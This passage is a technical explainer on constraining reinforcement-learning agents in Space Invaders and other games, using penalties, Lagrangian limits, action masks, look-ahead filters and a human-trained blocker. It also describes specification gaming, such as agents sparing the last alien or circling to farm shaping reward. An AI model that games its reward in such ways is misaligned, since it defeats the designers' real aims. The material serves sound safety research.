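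Even a correct potential Φ falls with any damage, including damage from the aliens' shots, so the agent receives negative rewards for events it may not have caused. These rewards cancel in the total but add noise during the episode. A penalty that applies only to the player's own shots avoids that noise but may change the best policy.

Researchers can combine penalties and reward shaping. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) used a small task with a deliberate gap between the reward and the true aim. It used potential-based shaping to make the task learnable for a deep Q-network and a separate penalty with a fixed weight to discourage exploiting the gap. The equivalent in Space Invaders would be a potential for the shield's value and a penalty for any shots the experimenter wants to rule out even when they increase the total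 reward.

### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

Constrained learning avoids having to guess the penalty. The experimenter chooses a limit d on the expected number of shield shots per episode, and training searches for the highest return within it:

maximise E[return] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here C is the number of shield shots in an episode. The agent trains on its usual reward minus a weight λ for each shield shot. After every batch of play, the program compares the average count Ĉ with the limit and adjusts the weight:

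λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this rule, with an upper bound on λ as well, to keep a vehicle's average power use within a budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the weight as a learned price for violating the constraint.

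If each shot at a shield carries a penalty, an agent that learns well first gives up the shield shots that earn the fewest points. Careless shots that earn nothing should disappear under a small penalty, while the agent may still cut a slit that brings in many points if the damage limit allows it. The experimenter only has to set the total damage allowed.

The worked example also shows how the rule can become unstable. Suppose the agent can break one shield per life, the limit is 0.5 per life, and η is 0.1. While the agent breaks every shield, λ rises by 0.05 per update and passes 0.31 on the seventh. An agent that responded immediately would then stop breaking shields, λ would fall below 0.31, and the agent would start again. It would meet the limit on average by alternating between a policy that breaks every shield and one that breaks none.

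Real agents need time to adapt. If the agent keeps breaking shields for another five updates, λ climbs to 0.60 before the behaviour changes. It then takes six updates to fall below 0.31 and five more to reach 0.05. Both λ and the number of broken shields swing back and forth, with the number of broken shields lagging behind λ.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that the method is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data, but the guarantee doesn't cover the swings along the way. In this example, the optimal policy would break the shield at random in half the lives. A Q-learning agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate cannot represent such a policy.

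Another problem with a limit of zero is that λ can never fall, because the count cannot go below the limit. If exploration or repeated actions produce an occasional shield shot, the penalty keeps growing unless the experimenter caps it, even though the agent cannot do any better.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attributed the swings to the ordinary rule responding only to the accumulated excess. They added a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, as engineers do in many control systems. This damped the oscillations and improved results on Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances that push the cost away from its target. It treats both earlier rules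 as special cases and reports less oscillation in simulations.

### Limits and penalties in Doom

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) compares fixed and adjustable penalties in six tasks built on the shooting game Doom. In one task, Collateral Damage, the agent stands still with a rocket launcher and has to hit distant, fast-moving enemies without harming neutral figures nearby. It has to judge what will be in the rocket's path, much as a player under a shield does, but a bad shot harms others rather than the agent's own protection.

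The researchers trained every agent with a version of PPO for 500 million steps and averaged the results over five runs. In the table, higher levels are harder, and each entry gives the reward before any deduction, followed by the cost.

| Penalty during training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.61 / 41.06 | 53.58 / 61.13 | 34.86 / 84.44 |
| Fixed | 68.71 / 24.04 | 21.86 / 8.19 | 3.93 / 1.35 |
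| Adjusted by the ordinary rule | 29.09 / 5.61 | 18.87 / 5.61 | 12.22 / 5.29 |
| Adjusted with the extra control terms | 43.27 / 5.03 | 27.23 / 5.12 | 14.51 / 4.97 |

The fixed penalty was too weak on the first level, where the agent kept most of its reward but also more than half of its cost. On the third level, it was so strong that the agent lost almost nine-tenths of its reward. Both versions with an adjusted penalty ended with costs close to 5 on every level. The version with extra control terms earned between 19 and 49 per cent more reward than the one with the ordinary rule.

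Other tasks show the same two failures of a fixed penalty. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and avoids poison, its reward fell from 53.16 to 0.01 because it avoided nearly all the poison by collecting almost nothing. In Detonator's Dilemma, where the agent shoots explosive barrels and can injure itself and others, the fixed penalty reduced the cost on the hardest level only from 23.72 to 19.79. The version with the extra control terms reduced it to 4.87.

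Even with the best method, making the agent safer substantially reduced its reward. On the first level of Collateral Damage, the agent with the extra control terms earned 55 per cent as much reward as the unpenalised agent. Some of that loss may come from poor learning, since the researchers designed the tasks so that an agent can always avoid the costs. An agent trained on all three levels in turn earned a reward of 15.32 on the third and hardest level, compared with 11.46 for an agent trained only on that level, at about the same cost. The researchers suggest that starting with easier levels keeps the agent from becoming too cautious. An agent in Space Invaders might similarly benefit from learning to play well before the limit on shield shots becomes strict.

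An agent can also have a low cost because it is incompetent. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trained several learners to control simulated bodies with a speed limit. After a million steps, two of the comparison methods had almost no violations because they had not yet learned to move fast enough to break the limit. In one task, the paper's own method began with no cost, exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps as it learned to move faster, and then came back under it. Anyone who tests a limit on shield shots should therefore report the score and the time spent under the shields as well as the number of shield shots.

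### Bonuses for staying intact

An experimenter might prefer to reward the agent for protecting itself, with a small bonus at each decision while the shields are intact or the cannon has not been destroyed. This can make leaving the level unfinished yield more reward than finishing it.

Suppose one alien remains, the agent's risk of death is 0.002 per decision, and the episode ends when the last alien dies. Killing the alien earns 1. Leaving it alive brings the bonus b at every decision until the agent is hit, which is worth

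b / (1 − 0.99 × 0.998) ≈ 83.5b

Any bonus above 0.012 therefore makes it better to spare the alien. This threshold is only about a quarter of the 0.05 per decision that the agent normally earns by shooting.

The incentive to leave the last alien alive is much weaker if a new wave follows. If the new wave doubles the risk of death but lets the agent score again, leaving the alien alive is the better choice only when the bonus exceeds about 0.36 per decision. Whether a given bonus is harmful can therefore depend on what the program does at the end of a level.

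Shaping has also gone wrong in this way outside video games. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. A potential based on the distance to the goal would have penalised the return half of each circle. Bahrpeyma explains that individual steps around such a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop. For the same reason, a shield potential gives the agent no incentive to keep the last alien alive.

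Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, tested survival as the only objective, without rewards, in several Atari games, including Space Invaders. Small neural networks occupied a row of cells, and at every step each network had some chance of placing a slightly altered copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell. A network disappeared when it met the game's condition for death, so networks that lived longer tended to leave more copies.

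In Schmidgall and Hays's version of Space Invaders, destroying the final alien ended the game and the network's life. The networks that evolved shot all but one of the aliens, which made survival easier, and then dodged the last one's fire. Schmidgall and Hays mention that the shields offer temporary cover, but they do not report how often the networks damaged them, so it is unclear whether selection for survival would reduce shield shots.

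Similar behaviour appeared in the other games. In Pong, where a network died if it lost a point, the networks found a position in which the paddle could stay still while the opponent returned the ball to the same spot indefinitely. In one version of Boxing, a network died when its opponent took the lead, and the match ended early if either side reached 100 points. Networks that won quickly did well at first, but networks that scored only when necessary and let the two-minute clock run out gradually replaced them.

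## Removing the action by rule or by look-ahead

A penalised agent has to fire into its shields before it can learn not to. An experimenter can avoid that by making the shot impossible. One way is an action mask, a rule that removes certain actions in certain states. Another is a look-ahead filter, which tests actions in simulation first.

### A rule for the cannon

The simplest mask takes a few lines:

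```
if the cannon is under a shield:
    allowed = {do nothing, move left, move right}
else:
    allowed = all six actions
play the allowed action that the agent rates highest
```

The rule has to remove all three actions that include a shot. The agent can still move, so it can step out from behind the shield and fire. A policy-gradient agent would draw at random from the allowed actions instead of taking the highest-rated one.

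Being under a shield is only a rough sign that a shot will hit it. The shot leaves from the cannon's barrel, so a cannon with one edge under the shield may have a clear line of fire, and the rule then forbids a good shot. The rule also forbids firing through a hole that is already open. In the variants of the game with sliding shields, it can both forbid shots that would miss the shields and allow shots that would hit them. If a shot takes six frames to reach the shields and they slide one pixel every two frames (invented numbers), they will have moved three pixels by the time it arrives. A rule with fixed screen coordinates also fails in the standard game if someone shifts the shields.

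A better rule tests the column above the barrel:

```
x = the barrel's column on the screen
t = the number of frames a shot needs to reach the shields
if no shot is in the air and column x will contain shield after t frames:
    allowed = {do nothing, move left, move right}
```

This version lets the agent shoot through a finished slit but still prevents it from cutting one, because every shot that would deepen the slit hits the shield.

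Neither version controls what happens when the emulator repeats an earlier action, as the current research version sometimes does. If the agent fires while moving towards a shield, a repeat under the shield usually does no harm, because the previous shot is still in the air. But if that shot has just hit an alien, the cannon fires into the shield. Extending the forbidden zone by a few pixels on each side would prevent most such accidents, but it would also block some good shots near the edges.

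### Masks inside the learner

A mask also has to enter the learning formulas. A policy-gradient network produces a score z for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b)

The sum runs over all six actions. To mask an action, the program first sets that action's score to minus infinity or, in practice, to a huge negative number such as −100,000,000. The exponential is then 0, and the remaining probabilities still add to 1.

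*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through an example with four actions. The same calculation can be done for the six actions in Space Invaders. If all six have equal scores, each has a probability of 1/6. If the agent moves left and the return that follows is 1, the update raises the score for moving left in proportion to 0.83 and lowers each of the other five in proportion to 0.17. If the three firing actions are masked, each remaining action has a probability of 1/3. The update is then 0.67 for moving left, −0.33 for each of the other two allowed actions, and exactly 0 for the three firing actions.

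Huang and Ontañón prove that this is a correct policy gradient for the policy that includes the mask. In any state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies. Because the gradient for a masked score is zero, a masked agent doesn't learn directly whether firing under a shield is good or bad.

In Q-learning, the mask must apply in two places: when the agent chooses an action and when the program computes the target. Suppose the agent moves under a shield and receives no reward. In the new state the best allowed action has an estimated value of 2.0, while firing, which the mask forbids, has an estimate of 3.0. With γ = 0.99, the correct target is

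0.99 × 2.0 = 1.98

A careless program takes the maximum over all six actions and gets

0.99 × 3.0 = 2.97

The error does not correct itself, because the agent never fires under the shield and so gets no experience there that could lower the estimate of 3.0. The network may keep the estimate high because firing earns reward in the open. One step earlier, the target is 2.94 instead of 1.96, so the agent would move under shields to take shots that the mask always blocks. In Double DQN, the mask has to apply to the copy of the network that selects the best next action.

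If the target is correct, Q-learning with a table of values finds the best policy that the mask permits. *β-DQN* (2025) gives a closely related theorem for a mask that excludes actions the agent has rarely tried. Learning then converges to the best values achievable with the remaining actions. Such proofs do not extend to neural networks.

Some formal treatments describe a mask differently. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) keeps the forbidden action available but makes it lead to a dead end, a state with no rewards and no exit. The forbidden action then has a value of 0. That works in Space Invaders as long as no reward is negative. If an experimenter adds penalties, the allowed actions can all have values below 0, which makes the forbidden action the best choice.

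### Changing the action after the choice

A program can also let the agent choose freely and then replace a forbidden action, rather than masking forbidden actions before the choice. The two methods can lead to different play. Suppose an agent under a shield values firing at 3.0, moving left at 2.0 and doing nothing at 1.5. If firing is masked, the agent moves left, but if the program replaces every forbidden action with "do nothing", it stands still. A more careful replacement removes only the shot, so that "move left while firing" becomes "move left".

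Replacement also raises the question of which action the learner should credit. Say the agent chose "fire" and the program played "do nothing". There are three options:

- **Credit "fire" with what followed.** The agent learns that firing under a shield is exactly as good as standing still, so it has no reason to stop choosing it.
- **Credit "do nothing".** The record is now true, and Q-learning can use it, since its target doesn't depend on why the agent took an action. A policy gradient does depend on it. If the policy fires with probability 0.90 and does nothing with probability 0.02, the program plays "do nothing" 92 per cent of the time, or 46 times as often as the formula assumes.
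- **Credit "fire" and subtract a penalty.** The agent learns to stop choosing the shot, although the shot never takes place.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared options like these on two benchmark tasks. The penalty worked best. Crediting the replacement action made training worse, possibly because the agent's own policy would rarely have chosen that action. The paper recommends crediting the safe action only with methods, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. It also found masking easy to implement and effective when the agent chooses from a short list of actions, as in Atari games.

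The third option still requires choosing the size of the penalty, but setting it too low is less dangerous than before. If the agent ignores the penalty and keeps proposing shots, the program still replaces them.

### Masks against penalties

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent had to send a worker to collect resources and earned one point for each harvest and one for each delivery. To give an order, it first had to pick a square with a unit it could command. On the largest map, usually only 2 of 576 squares qualified, and the game discarded orders to the rest. Some agents had a mask that removed the useless squares, and others received a penalty for picking them. All trained with PPO for 500,000 steps.

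The table shows the average return over the last ten episodes, across four runs. The penalty column shows results for the smallest penalty, 0.01, which did at least as well as the larger ones on every map. The last column shows results for agents that trained with the mask and then played without it.

| Map | Mask | Penalty of 0.01 | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
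| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 25.93 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 1.00 | 17.32 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 17.37 |

On all but the smallest map, the penalised agents learned almost nothing useful. With a penalty of 1, agents on the three smaller maps stopped picking useless squares altogether but earned almost nothing.

Huang and Ontañón also tried a version of masking that chose actions from the masked probabilities but updated the network as if there were no mask. It reached similar returns, but on the largest map it took 49 per cent of the training time to do so, compared with 18 per cent for the correct version. Its policy also changed much more abruptly between updates.

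The gap between masks and penalties would probably be far smaller in Space Invaders than in μRTS, because a random agent in Space Invaders hits aliens from the start, whereas one in μRTS almost never gives a valid order on a large map. A mask would still have the advantage of needing no tuning and no violations to learn from. Reboul and colleagues argue that whether an action is permitted is a fixed fact that one attempt can establish, but a penalty mixes that fact into a noisy reward that the agent can only average over many attempts.

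They also study how to learn a mask when nobody can write it down in advance. In their model, each attempt reveals an exact score for the action, and the mask depends on d known features of the situation. A sensible algorithm then makes at most d mistakes. If the screen's 160 columns were the only features that mattered, an agent could map static, undamaged shields with at most 160 bad shots. The unsupervised agent of Saunders and colleagues fired more than ten thousand bad shots. This comparison favors the algorithm, since a real shield changes with every hit and an agent that sees only pixels would first have to learn to recognize columns.

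### Taking the mask away

The last column of the table shows that agents kept some of their skill without the mask. Even so, on the 16 × 16 map they picked a useless square about 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. These orders were discarded, so the agents lost only time.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse collapse in Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration with 43 actions. With the largest network tested, agents trained with a mask averaged 45.6 points with the mask in place and −0.9 without it. Agents trained without one reached 43.9. In a simpler task of opening doors along a corridor, removing the mask cut the return from about 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

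The difference from μRTS may be partly due to which actions were masked. The Craftax mask removed dangerous actions, such as stepping into lava, as well as useless ones. Shooting a shield resembles a dangerous action, since the game carries it out and the damage stays. But one chip in a shield does far less harm than lava, so an agent that lost its mask in Space Invaders would more likely decline gradually than collapse.

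Zabounidis and colleagues trace the collapse to the network's internal features. In agents trained with a mask, the features were similar whether an action was valid or not, with a correlation of about 0.8 or higher, because nothing in training rewarded telling the two cases apart. When the researchers trained the network to predict valid actions from the same features, the correlation fell to about 0.4. When these predictions replaced the true mask, the Craftax agent scored 43.2.

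The paper also explains why training without a mask can go wrong. When an action is useless in the states an agent visits early on, each update lowers its probability there. The network shares its weights between states, so the probability also falls in states the agent has not yet reached, including those where the action is essential. For a simplified network with n actions, the probability in such a state is at most

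e^(−K) / n

where K is the total downward push so far. In Craftax, the probability of taking a staircase down, measured on staircases, fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames.

A penalty for shooting shields could, in the same way, also discourage the agent from firing when no shield is in the way. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the agent has not yet visited the states where the action is useful, and a Space Invaders agent takes unobstructed shots from its first game. Rewards for hitting aliens would counteract this effect.

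Even when a mask is still available after training, an experimenter can leave it out by accident. According to the documentation for Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, a library that includes a masked version of PPO, users need special evaluation functions for agents with masks. An experimenter who counts shield shots with the ordinary functions may be testing the agent without the mask it trained with.

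### Simulating the next few steps

The rule for the cannon requires someone to describe the shields' geometry in advance. Giacobbe and colleagues designed their look-ahead filter to leave such calculations to the emulator. The filter needs only a test that labels each state safe or unsafe. For shield shots, a state would be unsafe if the player's shot had just removed part of a shield.

Before each action, the program saves the state of the game and tries out sequences of H steps:

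```
for each action a, from the agent's highest-rated to its lowest:
    if at least one sequence of H steps starting with a stays safe:
        play a and stop
if no action passed:
    play the agent's highest-rated action
```

The agent keeps its preferred action whenever that action has a safe continuation. If no action can avoid an unsafe state within H steps, the filter does not intervene and the agent follows its original policy.

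With n actions, the program may have to check up to n^H sequences of H actions. For H = 5, that is 7,776 sequences with six actions and almost 1.9 million with the console's full set of 18 joystick actions. The program therefore simulates what the agent would do anyway and tries alternatives only if that ends badly. It also remembers unsafe sequences from one step to the next. The extra computation is usually small.

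Giacobbe and colleagues tested the filter with H = 5 on two trained agents, DQN and IQN, a later refinement of deep Q-learning. Without further training, both agents then satisfied every property the researchers had classed as shallow, meaning that the agent can still avoid a violation ten frames or fewer before it would happen. One such property is not overheating the gun in Assault.

The filter did little for harder properties. DQN had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the filter, and IQN had none on 21. In Bowling, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses every pin, which is much further ahead than the program can search. The filter worked best where violations were easy to avoid or where the agent already avoided them in most runs.

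The slight rise in score mentioned earlier is an average over many games and properties, so we can't infer from it how sparing the shields would affect the score in Space Invaders.

### How far ahead a shield shot lies

For the filter to stop a shield shot, the simulation must last from the moment of firing until the shot hits. If the underside of the shield is d pixels above the barrel, the shot travels v pixels per frame and each step lasts k frames, then

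H ≥ d / (v × k)

rounded up to a whole number. The 2017 agent chose an action every four frames, so k = 4. The table uses travel times chosen for illustration.

| Frames from firing to impact | Steps needed | Possible sequences of six actions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 36 |
| 12 | 3 | 216 |
| 20 | 5 | 7,776 |
| 32 | 8 | 1,679,616 |

A horizon that is one step too short gives no protection. The simulation ends before the shot lands, so the program allows the agent to fire. One step later, the program finds that every sequence of actions ends in a hit, and it returns control to the agent.

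The necessary horizon also grows as the shield wears away. Suppose the underside is 12 pixels above the barrel and a shot travels 2 pixels per frame. The shot arrives after six frames, so H = 2, which covers eight frames, is enough. Once earlier damage has raised the underside by 6 pixels, the next shot takes nine frames to arrive, so the filter misses it. A horizon tuned on intact shields would therefore miss the last chips, which may matter most for the cannon's safety.

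A general search takes a lot of computation to reject a shield shot, because no later action can stop the shot. If the hit comes in the fifth step, the program has to try all 1,296 continuations of a firing action before it can reject that action. But since the continuations don't affect the shot, simulating one of them is enough. Six short simulations, one per action, would then replace the 7,776 sequences.

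The experimenter can also label the launch instead of the impact, so that a state is unsafe as soon as the player's shot is in the air below a shield. H = 1 is then enough, but the experimenter again has to work out which shots will hit, which makes the filter the same as the rule for the cannon.

Look-ahead cannot show whether sparing the shield is worthwhile, because the program would have to simulate the game until an alien's shot came through the hole. If that took 250 decisions, the number of possible sequences would have 195 digits. Someone must therefore judge that shield shots are bad before the filter can block them.

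### Replacing the emulator with a learned model

A look-ahead filter needs a simulator that it can save and restore, which Atari games offer but most other settings do not. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) instead uses a learned world model, a neural network that predicts how the game will continue. It builds on DreamerV2, an agent that trains its policy on sequences generated by such a model, and adds a network that predicts violations. It still relies on labels written by people to define those violations, in this case the labels of Giacobbe and colleagues.

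At each decision, the model simulates 512 continuations, each 15 steps long, in which the agent follows its current policy. Networks called safety critics estimate the violations beyond that point, and the program uses both to estimate the share of continuations that would stay safe for 30 steps, about two seconds of play. If that share is at least 99 per cent, the agent follows its current policy. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses the next action.

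This test is stricter than checking whether a safe continuation exists. Suppose an agent stays under a shield and fires with probability 0.05 at each decision. It can always do nothing instead, so the filter of Giacobbe and colleagues would intervene only when the agent was about to fire. But over 30 decisions, the agent has a 79 per cent chance of firing at least once. The learned filter would therefore keep the backup policy in control for as long as the agent remained under the shield and its firing probability stayed the same.

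Goodall and Belardinelli tested their filter during training in two shooting games. In Assault, a violation meant being hit or overheating the gun. In Seaquest, it meant being hit, running out of oxygen or surfacing at the wrong time.

| Game | Filter | Best episode score | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | no | 34,753 | 11,726 |
| Assault | yes | 57,504 | 8,579 |
| Seaquest | no | 11,400 | 15,697 |
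| Seaquest | yes | 7,040 | 4,889 |

Violations fell by 27 per cent in Assault and by 69 per cent in Seaquest. The best score rose by two-thirds in Assault and fell by 38 per cent in Seaquest, although the researchers judged the Seaquest learning curves comparable. Each figure comes from a single training run of 40 million frames, and the best episode of a run depends heavily on luck, so the scores are weak evidence of a gain or a loss. The drop in Seaquest violations is stronger evidence because it is so large.

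Thousands of violations remained in both games. The model has to learn to recognize violations from examples, which the agent can only provide by committing them. The researchers bound the error from using only 512 samples, but they assume that the model predicts the game correctly and leave its errors to future work. Those errors could be serious for shields, because a chip in a shield is only a few pixels, and a model that reproduces most of the screen well might still miss it.

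*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) makes the approach more rigorous for small problems. It limits the total probability ε of reaching an unsafe state and divides it among the steps. With ε = 0.15 and an episode of 1,500 decisions, each action may carry a risk of at most 0.0001, assuming that the backup policy takes over afterwards. If an action exceeds this limit, the backup policy acts instead. This suits a game in which the emulator sometimes repeats an old action, because the risk can include the chance of an accidental shot.

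The guarantee holds only if the backup policy is safe enough from the starting state and the program calculates the risks correctly. If the program knows the game's exact probabilities, the guarantee applies from the first step of training. If it has to estimate them, the guarantee is statistical. The proofs apply to problems small enough for a table of states, which excludes Atari screens. For larger problems, *RECREG* outlines a version with a learned world model, whose guarantees depend on how accurate that model is.

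### What the agent still prefers

A correct rule, or an exact filter with a long enough horizon, prevents every shield shot as long as it is running and the emulator carries out the action it receives. It does not guarantee a better score or a longer life. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, the agent gains 0.31 in discounted return, the quantity it maximises, by breaking its shield. A mask removes that gain but raises the expected number of hits from 13.5 to 25. If the shot would have opened a useful slit, the mask could also lower the score.

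Neither a mask nor a filter makes the agent value its shields. A filter added after training doesn't change the network's weights. A mask used during training does change what the agent learns, since the agent adapts to a game in which it can't fire from cover and might therefore spend less time under the shields. But its ratings for firing there still carry over from other screens.

An experimenter can measure whether the agent still prefers to shoot its shields without putting them at risk. The program records the agent's highest-rated action before the mask applies and calculates how often that action includes a shot when the cannon is under a shield and ready to fire. Masking alone gives the agent no incentive to lower that rate during training, but a penalty for each blocked proposal does. A falling rate would show that the agent's own ratings had changed.

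## Training a classifier on human decisions to block the shot

Anyone who knows where the shields are can write a rule that stops the cannon from firing into them. Many harmful actions are harder to define. A driving instructor, for example, can see that a learner is about to cause an accident without being able to list everything that makes a manoeuvre dangerous. Saunders and colleagues designed their procedure for such cases. A person blocks harmful actions for a few hours, and a classifier called the blocker learns from those decisions to do the same. In an interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), the lead author explains that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one.

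Space Invaders was a convenient trial for this procedure, though a hand-written mask would have been enough. The method needs a task slow enough for a person to step in. Saunders and colleagues rule out tasks that are fast by nature and warn that slowing a task down may make the agent's learning too slow.

### The procedure in Space Invaders

The researchers slowed the game down, started an untrained agent and watched every frame for about 4.5 hours. Saunders and Sastry took the role of overseer themselves. At each step, the procedure was as follows:

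```
the person sees the screen s and the agent's proposed action a
if a would send a shot into a shield:
    play the same movement without "fire"
    give the agent a penalty in place of the reward
    store (s, a, "blocked")
else:
    play a and give the ordinary reward
    store (s, a, "allowed")
```

They then paused the game and trained the blocker on the stored decisions. The blocker is a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that scans an image with small filters. It receives the screen in colour at 105 by 80 pixels, while the agent receives a grey version. Four layers of 16 filters process the image. The program then combines the result with the proposed action, because on the same screen the blocker may need to stop the cannon from firing but not from moving. Two layers of 20 units turn this combined input into a single number between 0 and 1.

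The researchers also corrected the labels by hand. They went through whole episodes and looked at individual frames where the network disagreed with the person.

The blocker stops an action whenever the classifier's output for it exceeds a threshold. For the researchers' purposes, missing a shield shot was worse than raising a false alarm, so they accepted some false alarms and chose a threshold at which the blocker should miss no shield shots. They suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

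The weighting of the examples also makes the blocker cautious. Shield shots are rare in the data, so a classifier that called everything harmless would nearly always be right. The researchers therefore gave blocked and allowed actions equal total weight. If one observation in 250 is a shield shot, an ideal classifier trained with these weights outputs 0.5 when the true probability of a shield shot is 0.4 per cent. With a threshold of 0.1, it would block any action with more than about a 0.045 per cent chance of being a shield shot.

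Once the blocker was ready, it replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The blocker stayed in place throughout with its weights fixed, so catastrophic forgetting in the agent's network could not affect it.

### Why a small penalty is enough

The agent receives a penalty whenever the blocker stops a shot. When researchers used a penalty alone, it had to outweigh whatever the agent could gain through the hole in the shield, and reward clipping limited it to 1. With a blocker there is no hole to gain from. Suppose the agent proposes "fire" under a shield and the blocker plays "do nothing". The next state s′ is the same as if the agent had chosen "do nothing" itself. If V(s′) is the value of playing on from there and no points arrive during the step, then

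Q(s, fire) = −1 + γV(s′)

Q(s, do nothing) = 0 + γV(s′)

The difference is 1, regardless of the discount factor or how useful a slit would have been. Even a much smaller penalty would rank the two actions correctly, but a larger difference is easier to learn.

The penalty also makes the blocker's job easier. If the agent proposes M shield shots and the blocker misses each with probability q, the expected number that get through is

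M × q

A lower threshold reduces q, and an agent that learns from the penalty reduces M. Random exploration limits how far M can fall.

### No shield shots, and the cost of false alarms

The agent never shot its shields while the blocker was running, and it still played well. According to the conference version by Saunders and colleagues, it also improved its score faster than the agent trained with a penalty alone. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the method reduced their rate about fiftyfold but did not eliminate them.

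Catching every shield shot over a long training run is much better evidence of a low miss rate than catching every one in a held-out set. If the blocker catches all of 100 held-out shield shots, the 3 / n bound allows a miss rate of up to 3 per cent. During training, random exploration alone may have produced thousands of proposed shield shots. If there were 10,000 and the blocker caught them all, the bound falls to 0.03 per cent, at least for the situations that this agent reached.

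The blocker's low miss rate comes with false alarms. The clearest evidence that these lower the agent's score comes from Pong. In the slides for *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, which include pages from a draft of the paper, Evans reports that the blocked agent learned as fast as the penalised one but ended with a slightly lower score because the blocker stopped some safe moves. The penalised agent caused hundreds of catastrophes before reaching its higher score. The 2017 paper reports no disadvantage for the blocked agents compared with the penalised ones, so the effect of the false alarms was probably small.

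The draft also reports how the Pong blocker behaved at different distances from the forbidden zone. It stopped downward moves when the paddle was just over 20 units away and interfered little beyond 23. The training data contained no frames closer than 20 units, because the person had always stepped in by then. In that range, the blocker correctly blocked every downward move but also needlessly blocked most upward ones, which would have taken the paddle away from the zone.

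In Space Invaders, a false alarm blocks a good shot and penalizes the agent for proposing it. The classifier always gives the same output for the same screen and action, so its mistakes recur in the same situations. If it wrongly blocks shots from just beside a shield, the agent will learn never to fire there. The agent may lose few points as a result, because it can move a step or two into the open. A classifier that mistook low-flying aliens for a shield would do more damage, since it would block shots when the agent most needs them.

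Some false alarms can be deliberate. Evans suggests that the person block actions well before they become dangerous, which makes up for slow reactions and may give the classifier a simpler boundary to learn. For the shields, the person would also block shots fired within a few pixels of each edge.

### The agent that stayed on the left

Collecting the labels was harder than one might expect from the 4.5 hours it took. Once the person had blocked the agent's shots at the left shield, the agent stayed to the left of that shield, where it could fire without a penalty. The person then had almost no shots to block under the other two shields.

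According to the conference version, labelling about 40,000 frames took four hours, or 0.36 seconds per frame. At that pace, the 70 hours that Saunders and colleagues estimated for a full set of examples would be enough to label 700,000 frames. The agent's starting position rotated between the left, the centre and the right, so there was no need to wait for it to reach the other shields.

The researchers explain the agent's behaviour as a response to the penalty. Another possible cause is that the agent was still acting almost at random while the person was watching. Learning began at step 50,000, so if the same settings applied during labelling, a person who labelled 40,000 frames would have finished before the network's first update. A cannon that moves left and right at random may take a long time to get far from its starting place. Changing the starting position helps whichever explanation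 is right.

The blocker is trained on one agent's actions under supervision but must later classify new actions by that agent or another. An experimenter should therefore count the blocked shots under each shield separately and keep labelling until every shield has enough. A set of 160 labelled shield shots could be split evenly, with about 53 per shield, or could come entirely from the left shield.

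Three starting positions vary where the cannon is, but not the rest of the screen. Late in a wave, the shields are worn and the aliens are lower, but an untrained agent seldom survives that long. The experimenter could save late-wave states from a stronger player's games and start some of the labelled episodes from them.

A program can also test the blocker without damaging the shields, by placing the cannon under each one and recording the blocker's rating of "fire" without playing the action. This works because the blocker's output depends only on the screen and the proposed action. The check is particularly useful for the middle and right shields, since the record of zero shield shots comes from games that began on the left.

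If new kinds of danger appear only late in training, better starting positions may not be enough. In the 2020 interview, Saunders says either the person has to watch the whole time or a program has to detect new situations and bring the person back.

### How long a person has to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost of human oversight with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total time the person spends. The average time to judge one observation is t, N is the number of labelled catastrophes the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophe. In Pong, they needed 120 catastrophes and saw one in every 166 observations, at 0.8 seconds each:

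0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been this careful from the start, perhaps because of earlier training on a similar game, collecting the same 120 catastrophes would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 110 days

of watching around the clock. The researchers doubt that a person can judge an observation in less than 0.1 seconds. Even at that speed, the job would take two weeks without a break.

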